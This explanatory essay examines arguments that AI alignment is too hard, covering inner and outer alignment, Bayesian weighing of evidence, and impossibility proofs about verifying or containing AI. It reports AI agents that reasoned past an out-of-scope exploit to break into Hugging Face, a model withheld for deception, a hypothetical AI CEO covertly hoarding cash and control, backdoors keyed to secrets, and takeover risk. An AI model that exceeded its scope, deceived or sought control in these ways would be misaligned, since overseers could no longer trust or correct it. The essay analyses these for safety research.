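# How to judge arguments that AI alignment is too hard, and demands for a concrete alternative

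## What the claim that AI alignment is too hard is about

AI alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend, or what is good for people. Some researchers argue that nobody can do this for very capable systems, or at least not in the time available. A difficulty argument is any argument that alignment is impossible, or too hard to achieve under stated conditions. Critics usually reply that these researchers have tried the wrong methods or should propose something better.

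The definition of alignment contains two standards that can conflict. If a factory owner wants an AI system to hide a chemical leak, a system that matches his intentions may harm his neighbours. An argument that one standard is too hard to meet may not apply to the other. Proof that people disagree about values, for instance, would not show that a system cannot follow one owner's instructions.

Superintelligence is AI much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. *The Problem* (2024), a position paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, defines it slightly more strictly, as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including military and economic ones. The institute sees no reason for progress to stop at the human level. It cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from scratch and could beat any human player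 after three days.

Whether today's models are aligned is a separate question from whether anyone can align a superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about later ones. Hubinger (2025), *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, argues that as long as people can read a record of what a model did and tell whether it was bad, developers can find faults, retrain the model and check again. They can no longer do this once the model's work is too complex for people to follow. Hubinger's colleague Jan Leike makes the same distinction in Leike (2026), *Alignment is not solved*, describing current alignment work as "on easy mode".

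AI systems can fail even when people can still follow their work. In 2026, AI agents from the company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one agent's written reasoning from an investigation of the attack. The agent reasoned that the exploit was outside the intended scope, but that the agents should continue because the task was impossible and peers were doing it. Investigators could read and understand this reasoning. The hardest cases in the dispute are systems whose work no overseer can follow in that way. The point at which overseers can no longer follow the work depends on the overseer and the task as well as the system, so they might be unable to follow a model's mathematics but still follow everything it did with a spreadsheet.

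### Three places where alignment can fail

Suppose the owner of a bottle factory tells an AI system to run the business profitably. Hubinger uses a similar case, an "AI CEO", because companies have an obvious commercial reason to train systems for this work.

The owner's first problem is specification, which means stating, or teaching by example, what an AI system should aim at. "Profitably" leaves out most of what he cares about, such as over how many years, within which laws, and at what risk to the staff. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described this mistake in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). In his example, a program runs a bottle factory for maximum productivity. The program achieves this, but it is the wrong target, and the unsaleable stock bankrupts the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

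Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The system tries things, a person or another program scores the results, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Outer alignment means giving a system the right training signal, including when it is more capable than its overseers. Suppose the owner now knows exactly what he wants and scores every plan himself. He can judge a plan to raise the price of green bottles, but not a refinancing that runs through eleven subsidiaries. He scores the refinancing by how sound it looks to him, so training favours plans that look sound. Hubinger uses "outer alignment" specifically for overseeing systems smarter than the overseer. Scalable oversight covers methods that might help people judge work too complex for them to check unaided.

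Even if the owner also scores every plan correctly, he may still end up with a system that has learned something he did not want. One system might earn top marks because it serves the owner's interests, and another because it has learned to build up the company's cash and keep control of it. The two behave identically whenever the owner checks, so training on his scores does not favor the first. They behave differently when he decides to sell the firm and nobody is watching the accounts. Inner alignment means ensuring that a trained system behaves well for reasons that carry over to situations nobody checked. Hubinger suspects that training on long tasks such as running a business makes the second system more likely, since money, influence and staying in operation help with almost any long-term goal.

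Writers do not all divide the subject this way, and many fold specification into outer alignment. The division is worth keeping because people offer an answer to one part as if it answered another. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, whom Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* interviewed about his optimism, points out that models trained on huge amounts of human writing come to understand human values fairly well without further teaching. If so, the factory owner can ask for the company to be run decently and expect the system to know what he means, which is real progress on specification. Whether the system then acts on what it knows is a matter of inner alignment. (Garriga-Alonso has other grounds for hope, among them that developers can fail many times and learn from it.)

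### A short history of the dispute

In May 1960, Wiener warned that before starting a machine too fast to interrupt, people must make sure its goal is the one they actually want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

In the 2000s and 2010s, much of the argument concerned one small organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, set out a design for a benevolent AI in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, and critics attacked the institute's reasoning, its plans, or both. When Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell published his objections in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), the institute's director replied that they were either correct, or incorrect in ways the institute had not yet clearly explained in writing.

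In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities) will kill everyone.

Researchers at the same company disagreed about how hard alignment is. Hubinger wrote in November 2025 that the evidence had not ruled out the possibility that alignment is hard, while Leike wrote in January 2026 that alignment was unsolved but increasingly looked solvable.

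On 10 November 2026, Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them, according to Gibbs (2026) in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. Christiano helped invent the standard technique of training models on human feedback, and he had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September.

Christiano's published figures are lower than his remark would suggest if it were read as a prediction that most people will die this way. In Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three, and warned that the numbers expressed a rough belief and did not come from a precise model. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview from November, he described the one-year risk of an AI takeover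 as more like 10% than 1%. These figures are still consistent with his remark, because few healthy adults face a 15% chance of dying from any other single cause within three years.

### Three questions that get confused

People in this dispute often answer a question that the other side did not ask. There are three to keep apart:

1. Is the claim true? That is, for the systems and conditions named, is alignment impossible or too hard?
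2. If it is, does the difficulty come from the problem itself or from the methods people have tried?
3. What should people do?

Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who had once held the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute, addressed all three in one blog post, Goertzel (2010), *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. Goertzel wrote that he had never seen a clear argument for this claim, and that he doubted most of the premises he could reconstruct. He also doubted that provable safety was a feasible method, partly because nobody knows how to turn "friendliness" into a precise mathematical goal. He proposed building early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot helpers, studying their ethics by experiment, and using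 the results to decide the next step.

Goertzel's argument depends on whether he was right to reject the premises, which was his first point. His second point doesn't support that rejection, because if only a proof could make AGI safe and we can't get one, the institute's conclusion becomes grimmer. His proposal also depends on the rejection, because anyone who accepts the Scary Idea will regard the experiments as the danger, as he acknowledged.

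An earlier complaint, from Bill Hibbard, belongs under the third question. The institute had advised people to ignore the politics of AI design, and in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) objected that it did not say what they should do instead. That may have been a fair criticism of the advice, but it has no bearing on how hard alignment is.

Pessimists can also blur the questions. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". Read strictly, this claim leaves open whether better methods exist. Pessimism about alignment also does not settle what to do. In a 2026 statement that Großmann quotes, MIRI says all AI development should stop until someone has solved alignment. Großmann denies that anyone can reliably guarantee alignment in open-ended use, but wants the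 technical work to continue as one form of risk control alongside political and institutional measures. Christiano expects people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and he joined OpenAI's board to work on its safety oversight.

### Weighing evidence with Bayes' rule

Where no proof settles the first question, a reader has to weigh evidence. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic, and it is simplest with odds, which compare the probability that a hypothesis is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The rule is:

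posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before an observation and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under another. In symbols, with H for the hypothesis, E for the observation, and P(E|H) for the probability of E if H is true:

P(H|E) / P(not H|E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|not H)]

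This follows from P(E) × P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H), where both sides are the probability that H and E are both true. The same equation holds with "not H" in place of H. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E) and leaves the rule.

Suppose a kitchen fire breaks out on one evening in a thousand, so the prior odds of a fire are 1 to 999. A smoke alarm sounds on 90% of evenings with a fire and on 3% of evenings without one, mostly because of toast. The likelihood ratio is 90/3, or 30, so when the alarm sounds, the posterior odds are 30 to 999, a probability of about 3%. The alarm is strong evidence of a fire, but a fire is still unlikely. Anyone who hears it should still get up and look, because ignoring a real fire could do so much harm, but that decision doesn't follow from the rule alone. The green light that shows the alarm's battery works is just as likely to be on with a fire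 as without one, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and seeing it doesn't change the odds.

Much of the disagreement over alignment is about which of these two signals the good behaviour of today's models resembles. In Hubinger's view, it is fairly close to the green light. Suppose, using invented numbers, that today's models had a 90% chance of behaving well if superintelligence will be manageable and a 60% chance if it will not. The likelihood ratio in favour of "manageable" is then 1.5, so somebody who started at even odds moves only to 3 to 2, or 60%.

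A reader can also use the rule in reverse, to work out how strong the evidence behind a change of mind would have to be. Transformer reported that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Between the midpoints of those ranges, the odds fall about twelvefold. If new evidence alone moved him, he must think that evidence is roughly twelve times more probable if humanity survives AI than if it does not. That is a lot to expect from tests on models that people can still check. He may instead have found a flaw in the reasoning behind his old estimate, in which case the prior was wrong and the new evidence need not have been so strong.

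Likelihood ratios from several observations can be multiplied only if each observation adds information that the others don't contain. For example, two smoke alarms above the same toaster are not two separate pieces of evidence for a fire. Similarly, ten good test results from closely related models, all on tasks that people can check, may provide little more evidence than one.

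## Establish which claim is being made

The claim "alignment is too hard" is too vague to evaluate with Bayes' rule. One person may mean that no aligned superintelligence could ever exist, and another that nobody will have one ready by 2035. They could agree about every experiment and still disagree about whether the claim is true. To test it, a reader has to specify which AI systems it covers, what would count as success, the deadline, the number of attempts, and the methods allowed.

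"Nobody can align an AI that runs a company" could mean many things. A more specific version could turn out to be false: "By the end of 2030, no developer relying on human feedback will produce a system that runs a bottle factory at a profit for a year and hides nothing from the owner that a thorough audit would find." With this version, both sides would know what they were arguing about, though it is much narrower and, even if true, might tell us little about superintelligence.

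### Five claims

Most difficulty arguments defend one or more of these claims.

| Name | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | No aligned system of the stated kind can exist | One such system, or a sound argument that one could exist |
| Guarantee | No general method can certify that systems of the stated kind will stay aligned in every situation | A method that does this |
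| Time | The work will take longer than the time available | Finishing the work before the deadline |
| First try | Developers will fail on the first critical try, the first time they run a system able to cause irreversible catastrophe | Success on that run, or proof that people could recover from a failure |
| Methods | Present methods cannot align the stated systems | Present methods aligning one of them |

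The existence claim, that no aligned system is possible, is the strongest. If it is true, more time, more attempts and new methods are useless. The other claims could all be true even if an aligned system is possible.

People often mistake the guarantee claim for the existence claim. No employer can certify that a new accountant will never steal, though many accountants never do. Similarly, an AI system could behave well for decades even if no one could prove beforehand that it would. That record would be consistent with the guarantee claim, which alone gives no reason to expect bad behavior.

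A new method that worked would not refute the methods claim either. The claim would still be true of the old methods, but it would no longer matter much.

The first-try claim is hard to test because the decisive experiment might kill everyone, so evidence has to come from earlier, safer systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger proposes getting it from "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in a known way. Because the researchers know the fault, they can check whether a training method removes it. If they could repeatedly predict the results, the first-try claim would become less likely. It would not be refuted, because a far more capable system might respond differently.

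### What "impossible" commits someone to

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) complained about people who declare friendly AI impossible as soon as they hear of it. He argued that anyone who calls a problem unsolvable is making a claim about every approach that anyone has thought of or ever will. People once said such things about flying machines and trips to the Moon. He wrote that "it only takes a single counterexample to falsify a universal quantifier", and he offered humans as a counterexample, because they are minds too and some of them are nice and wish they were nicer.

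That counterexample refutes the claim that no mind can be friendly, but not the narrower claim that no mind *far more capable than people* can be friendly. Most people who make the existence claim about AI probably mean the narrower one. Yudkowsky's general point still applies to them. A list of failed methods isn't enough, because their argument has to cover methods nobody has invented. In the same passage he moved from an existence claim to a time claim, saying it was more likely that the problem was solvable but that nobody would solve it in time.

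People also use "impossible" in a weaker sense, to mean "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky distinguished this from a mathematical proof, which depends on stated axioms, and admitted that all his own uses of the word had been of the weaker kind. An essay of his on the site Read the Sequences recalls his younger self insisting that nobody could prove an AI correct. Not seeing a way is still evidence of impossibility, because people are more likely to fail to find a solution if none exists. The strength of that evidence depends on who has looked and for how long, so failing to think of a solution in an afternoon is very weak evidence.

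Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes both of these passages and tries to establish impossibility in the stronger, mathematical sense. He also complains, fairly, that nobody has proved the control problem solvable, but the lack of such a proof doesn't show that the problem is unsolvable. His conclusion that people can hope for safer AI but never for AI that is 100% safe is a claim about guarantees. To get from there to despair, he adds that anything short of 100% is not enough when humanity's existence is at stake. That premise concerns how much risk people should accept, so a theorem about computation could not establish it.

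### How high the bar is

Yudkowsky would settle for far less than 100%. In *AGI Ruin*, which MIRI hosts on its website, he says he would accept a powerful AGI that did one crucial job with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment", he writes. A system that killed most people would not be aligned by the definition used in the previous section. But the low standard makes his claim stronger, because developers who cannot meet it cannot meet a higher one. He also believes that nearly all of the difficulty is in meeting this low standard. He thinks a developer who could avoid near-certain extinction could probably get the risk under 5% with only slightly more effort.

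Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on people agreeing about what is good. He can accept the common reply that such disagreement makes perfect alignment a silly goal, because his argument is about whether there will be survivors, and hardly anybody disputes that there should be.

Yudkowsky also requires that the system be powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AGI. His example of a task on that scale is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI, though he says he does not advocate this. He notes that a sponge is perfectly safe but will not prevent another company from destroying the world six months later. A harmless chatbot would therefore not refute his thesis. An agreement that reliably stopped other developers might remove the need for such a powerful system. Yudkowsky's answer is that restraint by the big companies only delays the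 deadline, unless progress in both computer hardware and software stops worldwide.

He explicitly rejects the existence claim. In *AGI Ruin*, he writes that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares what is missing to a small change in the design of neural networks. For decades, most networks used the sigmoid, a complicated and fragile function. Researchers eventually found that a much simpler function, the ReLU, worked better. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and outputs zero for everything else. The solutions to alignment may be equally simple, but developers don't know them yet.

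He also grants that people could find those solutions if they had a century and unlimited retries. He expects the combination described by the time, first-try and methods claims to be fatal, and adds that either the time limit or the single try would be a terrifying challenge without the other. So someone who replies that alignment is possible in principle isn't disagreeing with him. A relevant reply would have to argue that there is more time than he thinks, that people could recover from a serious failure, or that methods tested on weaker systems will carry over to dangerous ones.

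At the other extreme, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, judged alignment by a standard of perfection in October 2026. OpenAI had just scrapped a model that it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed that it was deceptive. The Information published an interview with Russell about the decision under the headline *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, which omits the word "perfectly". According to a fuller account in Ukrainian, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell said that a machine that is perfectly aligned and knows exactly what people want is unattainable. He said that he had first used the term "alignment" for this in 2014 and now regretted it, because people had come to believe that such a machine was the only solution.

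Somebody who is fairly relaxed about AI could accept all of that, because a system can be imperfect and still be safe. Russell's more worrying claim is about what he calls the "standard model" of AI, in which a person states an objective in advance and the machine works out how to achieve it. He says this method worked in laboratories, where a robot could do little except roll to the lift and greet visitors, but will fail for powerful systems in the real world if nobody can state the objective completely and correctly. He would be proved wrong if somebody stated such an objective, or if a powerful system pursued an incomplete one without doing serious harm.

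Russell's policy proposal confirms that he is not claiming safe AI is impossible. He wants governments to certify models before companies can sell them, as they do with passenger aircraft, and there would be little point in a certificate that no model could ever earn. Aircraft certificates also show that a limited assurance can be useful. Each one covers a single design after long testing and doesn't require proof about every aircraft an engineer might build.

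### A title stronger than its argument

The argument in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* has three parts and differs from the existence claim its title suggests. Großmann first argues that alignment is ill-defined, because people's values conflict and change, and AI systems may themselves change them. He then argues that even if somebody fixed a definite target, nobody could reliably guarantee that a complex system would meet it wherever people use the system. Finally, he argues that even if a system did meet its target, society could still come to serious harm.

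The middle part is a guarantee claim. Großmann says that he does not consider every alignment problem unsolvable, and that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. The theorems he relies on concern the worst case, so particular systems may still be easy to check. Everything he says there is compatible with an aligned factory manager, or even an aligned superintelligence.

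Großmann argues that the lack of a guarantee matters in practice because rare failures add up. Suppose each use of a system independently has a one-in-a-million chance of failure. The chance of at least one failure in a million uses is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. A company can apologise for a wrong invoice and correct it, but a 63% chance is intolerable if any single failure could be irreversible. His argument is therefore much stronger when there is something like a critical try. For ordinary uses, it mostly supports the continued monitoring and repair he recommends.

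The last part of Großmann's argument would apply even if alignment were easy, so it isn't about difficulty. One of his examples is public consultations, where officials were protected from floods of comments because filing hundreds took a lot of labour. AI makes it easy, so assistants might each do exactly what their users wanted and together overwhelm the office. He also cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues, who built teams from models trained to follow the written principles of Anthropic's model Claude. The teams met business goals better than single models but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that no study of this kind has shown that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The results are therefore a reason to test groups of agents, but they can't show that perfectly aligned agents would go wrong together.

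### How much work it might take

There are many degrees of difficulty between "easy" and "impossible". Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a graph that marks five levels of difficulty: trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, and computer scientists have worked on it for more than fifty years without answering it.

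Hubinger uses the graph to place his own view. If developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, he puts alignment at the trivial or steam-engine end and does not expect Anthropic to fail, though he says it still could. He thinks an Apollo level of difficulty is "very possible". He is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP, but thinks it could come close. This is a serious warning, but it is far from an existence claim, since the Apollo programme did reach the Moon.

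The labels are vivid but vague. A post from early 2026, *How Hard a Problem Is Alignment*, attaches rough amounts of work to them, mostly with estimates from chatbots:

| Project | Person-years of work |
|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe, about 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | about 3.5 million |
| P versus NP so far | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI safety and alignment so far | 3,600–27,000 |

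These figures are very rough. Two chatbots gave ranges for alignment that barely overlapped, and the post uses the lowest and highest numbers from all the estimates. Even so, they show that P versus NP has taken perhaps a thousandth of the labour that Apollo did, though Olah's scale places it higher. Up to Apollo, the scale measures how much work a problem needs, but above that it measures how badly the problem needs a new idea, which a government can't get simply by hiring more people. Someone who places alignment near P versus NP is therefore making a methods claim as well as a claim about the amount of work.

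The scale also doesn't measure how many attempts are available. For a long time, steam engines worked well but often exploded and killed people, and engineers could study the wreckage. A problem that took no more work to solve than the steam engine could still be deadly if the first explosion killed everyone. So a person can put alignment at the steam-engine level and accept the first-try claim without contradiction.

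The difficulty level of alignment can also change over time. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, which divides Olah's scale more finely, allows that a newer model may need more advanced techniques than the one before. Developers would then have to keep their alignment methods ahead of what the latest systems require, and they might succeed for several generations before falling behind.

### How much time there might be

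"Too hard" is partly a claim about time, as a calculation with invented numbers can show. Suppose the remaining work on alignment will take 2 years with probability 0.3, 10 years with probability 0.4, or 40 years with probability 0.3. Suppose also that dangerous systems will arrive in either 3 or 12 years, with probability 0.5 each, regardless of how long the alignment work takes. Each cell below multiplies the two probabilities.

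| | Work takes 2 years | Work takes 10 years | Work takes 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years available | 0.15, in time | 0.20, too late | 0.15, too late |
| 12 years available | 0.15, in time | 0.20, in time | 0.15, too late |

The chance of finishing in time is 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.50. If a treaty or other delay guaranteed 12 years, it would rise to 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.70. Someone certain that only 3 years remained would put it at 0.30. All three estimates assume the same view of the technical problem, but a person who estimates 0.30 might call alignment too hard, while one who estimates 0.70 might call it fairly promising.

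Comparing averages would be misleading here. The chance of success is even, although the average amount of work is 16.6 years and the average time available is 7.5. The 40-year case raises the average amount of work without making the easier cases any harder.

Working faster can also help less than one would hope. If researchers doubled their speed, the work would take 1, 5 or 20 years, and the chance of finishing in time would still be 0.50. Five years is too long if only 3 are available, and twenty is too long in both cases. The chance stays the same because the example uses so few possible values, and a smoother spread would show some improvement. It is still worth asking which cases a proposed speed-up would change from late to on time.

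*How Hard a Problem Is Alignment* attempts a similar calculation about the real field. The author guesses that the work is about 10% done, or 20% without counting the more routine parts, and calls this a gut feeling. The number of researchers has been growing by roughly 20% a year. Five more years at that rate would multiply the total work done by about two and a half, bringing 10% to 25% and 20% to 50%. Growth of 50% a year would roughly quadruple the total, to 40% or 80%. The author hopes for at least five years before AGI and concludes that the field will very likely not finish in time. This conclusion depends heavily on the gut feeling, since a reader who thinks that 40% of the work is already done would get the opposite answer from the same growth rates.

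The assumption of independence may also be wrong. Rapid AI progress shortens the time available, but the AI systems it produces might speed up alignment research. Suppose such help raised the chance of finishing in the 3-year case from 0.3 to 0.6. The overall chance would then be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65. Hubinger favours using AI this way but warns that it could take a while, and that developers racing each other might not have that long.

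A finished method could also fail. If it had an 80% chance of working on the first critical try, the original 0.50 would fall to 0.40, and the 0.70 for an assured 12 years would fall to 0.56. Extra time would still help, but some danger would remain however long the developers waited, unless they used the time to make the method more reliable.

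## Check what a proof of impossibility proves

Several papers offer proofs that nobody can verify, contain or control advanced AI. If a proof is sound, no experiment can overturn it. But the theorems are often much narrower than the papers' titles, and most support only the claim that safety can't be guaranteed.

### Why no checker works for every program

Most of these proofs start from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop when run on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this problem is undecidable, meaning no single procedure can answer it correctly for every program and input.

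Suppose somebody had written such a procedure, called Halts. A programmer could then use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses Halts to check whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. Contrary then runs forever if Halts returns "stops", and stops if Halts returns "runs forever". If Contrary receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever Halts returns about it. Halts is wrong in this case, so a procedure that is always right can't exist.

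A perfect checker for harm can't exist either, because anyone who had one could use it to solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a procedure called Harmful always answers correctly whether running a given program on a given input would hurt anyone.
2. Take any program T and input I, and ask whether T stops on I.
3. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can't affect anything, and then opens a dam's floodgates above a village.
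4. The new program does harm if T stops on I. If T runs forever, the new program never reaches the floodgates.
5. So the answer that Harmful gives about the new program also settles whether T stops. Since this works for every T and I, Harmful would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Nobody has to run the new program, so the village is safe. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) uses this proof.

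Henry Rice had proved a more general result in 1953. Rice's theorem is about properties of what a program does, rather than how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property. The proof uses the same trick. Suppose a program that runs forever and does nothing lacks the property, and let Q be a program that has it. A new program that runs T on I and then behaves like Q has the property exactly if T stops. If the program that does nothing has the property, the proof uses a Q that lacks it and swaps the answers. The theorem applies to "never does harm" but not to "has fewer than a hundred lines", which anyone can check by counting.

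These theorems apply only to checkers that must give a correct yes or no for every program. A checker that may also answer "don't know" can be right every time it answers yes or no. For example, it could answer "safe" for short programs with no loops and no commands except addition, and "don't know" for everything else. Even Yampolskiy, who argues that advanced AI is uncontrollable, says people can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses.

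Four questions help to show what a theorem of this kind means for a real AI system:

1. Does it cover all programs, or the one that developers are building?
2. Does it concern the worst case or the typical one?
3. Does it rule out only certainty, or high probability as well?
4. Is it about checking a finished system, or does it also apply to building a system that people can check?

### All programs, or the one being built

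Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine as a program that takes the state of the world as input and acts on the world. They call it containable if some control strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows it to run otherwise. They assume that the program can simulate every other program, that its inputs can be arbitrarily complex, and that its language includes at least one command that harms humans. They conclude that no procedure can solve the containment problem.

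The theorem's definition requires the guard to allow every harmless run, so the theorem doesn't rule out a guard that blocks every run it can't confirm is harmless. Such a guard would prevent the harm but also block some useful work.

The step from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence is also doubtful. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. But an accountant who could work through any program by hand could still refuse if the last line was an instruction to poison her employer. A system might likewise be able to simulate every program, and have a harmful command available, without ever using that command. "Harmless" would then be the right answer for every input. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), a slightly later version of his paper, Yampolskiy himself notes that the proof works "only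 for arbitrary programs".

For one program and one yes-or-no question, some procedure always gives the right answer, because either "always print yes" or "always print no" is correct. People may not know which, and finding out may be extremely hard, but undecidability isn't what makes it hard. This is less reassuring when an AI agent downloads and runs whatever code it finds, because its behaviour depends on that code, and no procedure can predict the result for every program it might run.

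A system also becomes a new program each time it rewrites itself. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) models this with a rule that turns any program into its successor. The paper proves that, for rules meeting certain conditions, no procedure can decide for every program whether an update leaves its safety status unchanged. This is another application of Rice's theorem, with "keeps its safety status" as the property.

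He then infers that even if people know the current version is safe, no procedure can tell whether the next one will be. That doesn't follow. In his example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and each update produces a program that answers at most one input. The next version is never safe, so a procedure that always prints "no" is always right.

Other update rules do make the question undecidable. Suppose "safe" means behaving well on Mondays, and each new version does on Mondays what the old one would have done on Tuesdays. Knowing that the old version is safe then gives no general way to tell whether the new one is. But developers don't have to allow such a rule. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem need not apply to a system that can make only a small, fixed set of changes to itself, though such a system would lose some of its capacity to improve. He also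 says his results do not show that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

### The worst case, or the typical one

Yampolskiy deliberately considers the hardest version of the problem, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves the average and easy cases for future work. He reasons that anyone who could control that system could control any easier one. But proving that the hardest case can't be controlled doesn't show that easier ones can't be.

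His case that advanced AI is uncontrollable therefore needs more than theorems. He adds that progress will eventually force people to face the hardest case, with only one chance at it. He also argues that the available forms of control are inadequate. Confinement, shut-off switches and tripwires limit what a system can do, and he regards them as temporary measures at best. The alternative is to shape the system's goals, which he thinks developers probably have to do during design because they can't do it after deployment. These are serious arguments, but they are forecasts and engineering judgments, so a reader should weigh them as evidence rather than proof.

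In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) makes the boldest claims, calling alignment through machine learning a logical contradiction and offering five "pillars of impossibility". The most solid pillar concerns how long it takes to check whether a system is safe. Yao assumes that a system can produce any pattern of safe and unsafe behaviour on a given set of inputs. A logical formula with m true-or-false variables is a tautology if it is true for all 2^m combinations of their values. For a given formula, Yao constructs a system that behaves safely on exactly the combinations that make the formula true. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is a tautology, so a fast way to check safety would also be a fast way to recognise tautologies. Most computer scientists believe that no method is fast for all formulas.

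This shows at most that checking some systems would take impossibly long. The result also depends on how much failure people will tolerate. Yao proves it for tolerated failure rates below 2^−m, and then applies it to a tolerance of one in a billion. One in a billion is below 2^−m only if m is 29 or less, which means at most 2^29, or about 537 million, inputs. A computer can try that many, so at this tolerance the proof covers only systems small enough to check completely.

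Yao anticipates the objection that worst cases are rare, and replies that a capable misaligned system will search for edge cases and so turn ordinary use into the worst case. This reply has some merit, but the system would be searching for the worst input, while the theorem is about the worst system that anyone could hand to a checker. Developers have some choice over which system they build, though they could still end up with one of the bad ones if training produces a system that hides its faults, or if a saboteur designs it. Yao describes a system whose harmful behaviour depends on a secret key, so that finding that behaviour would be as hard as breaking a cipher. That is a good reason not to trust any check on a system built by a hostile expert, but it's much weaker evidence about what ordinary training produces.

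Another of Yao's main claims is that safe systems have "measure zero" among all possible systems, so somebody who chose a network's settings at random would have no chance of finding a safe one. The proof assumes that an arbitrarily small change can make any safe network unsafe, but that is true only of networks at the very edge of safety. If the law requires a lift cable to hold 1,000 kilograms and yours holds 2,000, the cable is still legal after losing a gram of strength. Yao's own simulation is also evidence against the claim, because 0.372% of 50,000 randomly chosen simple systems, about 186, fell below the hazard threshold. Besides, developers don't choose settings at random, and people can easily produce things on purpose that would almost never arise by chance, as they do when they write a sentence instead of a random string of letters.

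Yao's remaining pillars are that developers can't collect enough examples of rare disasters, that the rules of safety are too long for a network to store, and that training for capability works against safety. The first is a real difficulty, although pilots learn to handle engine failures in simulators. Yao only briefly sketches proofs of the other two.

Other papers are more cautious about worst cases. *Position* (2025) argues that training on human feedback can't be representative of many people, robust and computationally feasible all at once, but acknowledges that worst-case reasoning "may overstate the costs". Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* proves that, with enough objectives or agents, reaching agreement has an unavoidable overhead, however much computing power the agents have. The proof sets a minimum for that overhead but doesn't show whether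 it would be too large in practice.

### Certainty, or high probability

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that an alignment checker can have any two of three desirable properties, but not all three. A sound checker never passes a misaligned system, a complete checker passes every aligned one, and a tractable checker's running time stays manageable as systems get larger. For instance, an exam that fails everybody is sound and tractable, and an exam that passes everybody is complete and tractable.

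The argument assumes a broad class of neural networks and a definition of alignment that covers every possible input, so no finite set of tests can show that a network is aligned. Agarwal's first theorem is that a sound and complete checker can't be tractable. For ordinary feedforward networks, where information passes through the layers once, this assumes that P and NP are different, which is widely believed but unproved. For systems that can run any program, checking alignment is undecidable. Agarwal notes that deployed language models aren't in this second group, because they have a fixed context window and finite numerical precision. Checking them is therefore decidable, though it may be hopelessly slow.

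Agarwal's second theorem is that a sound and tractable checker can't be complete. The paper illustrates this with a simple system that receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold. The system counts as aligned if its threshold is 0.05 or less. Two systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same output except on numbers between 0.04 and 0.06. A tester who tries no number in that range must pass both systems or fail both.

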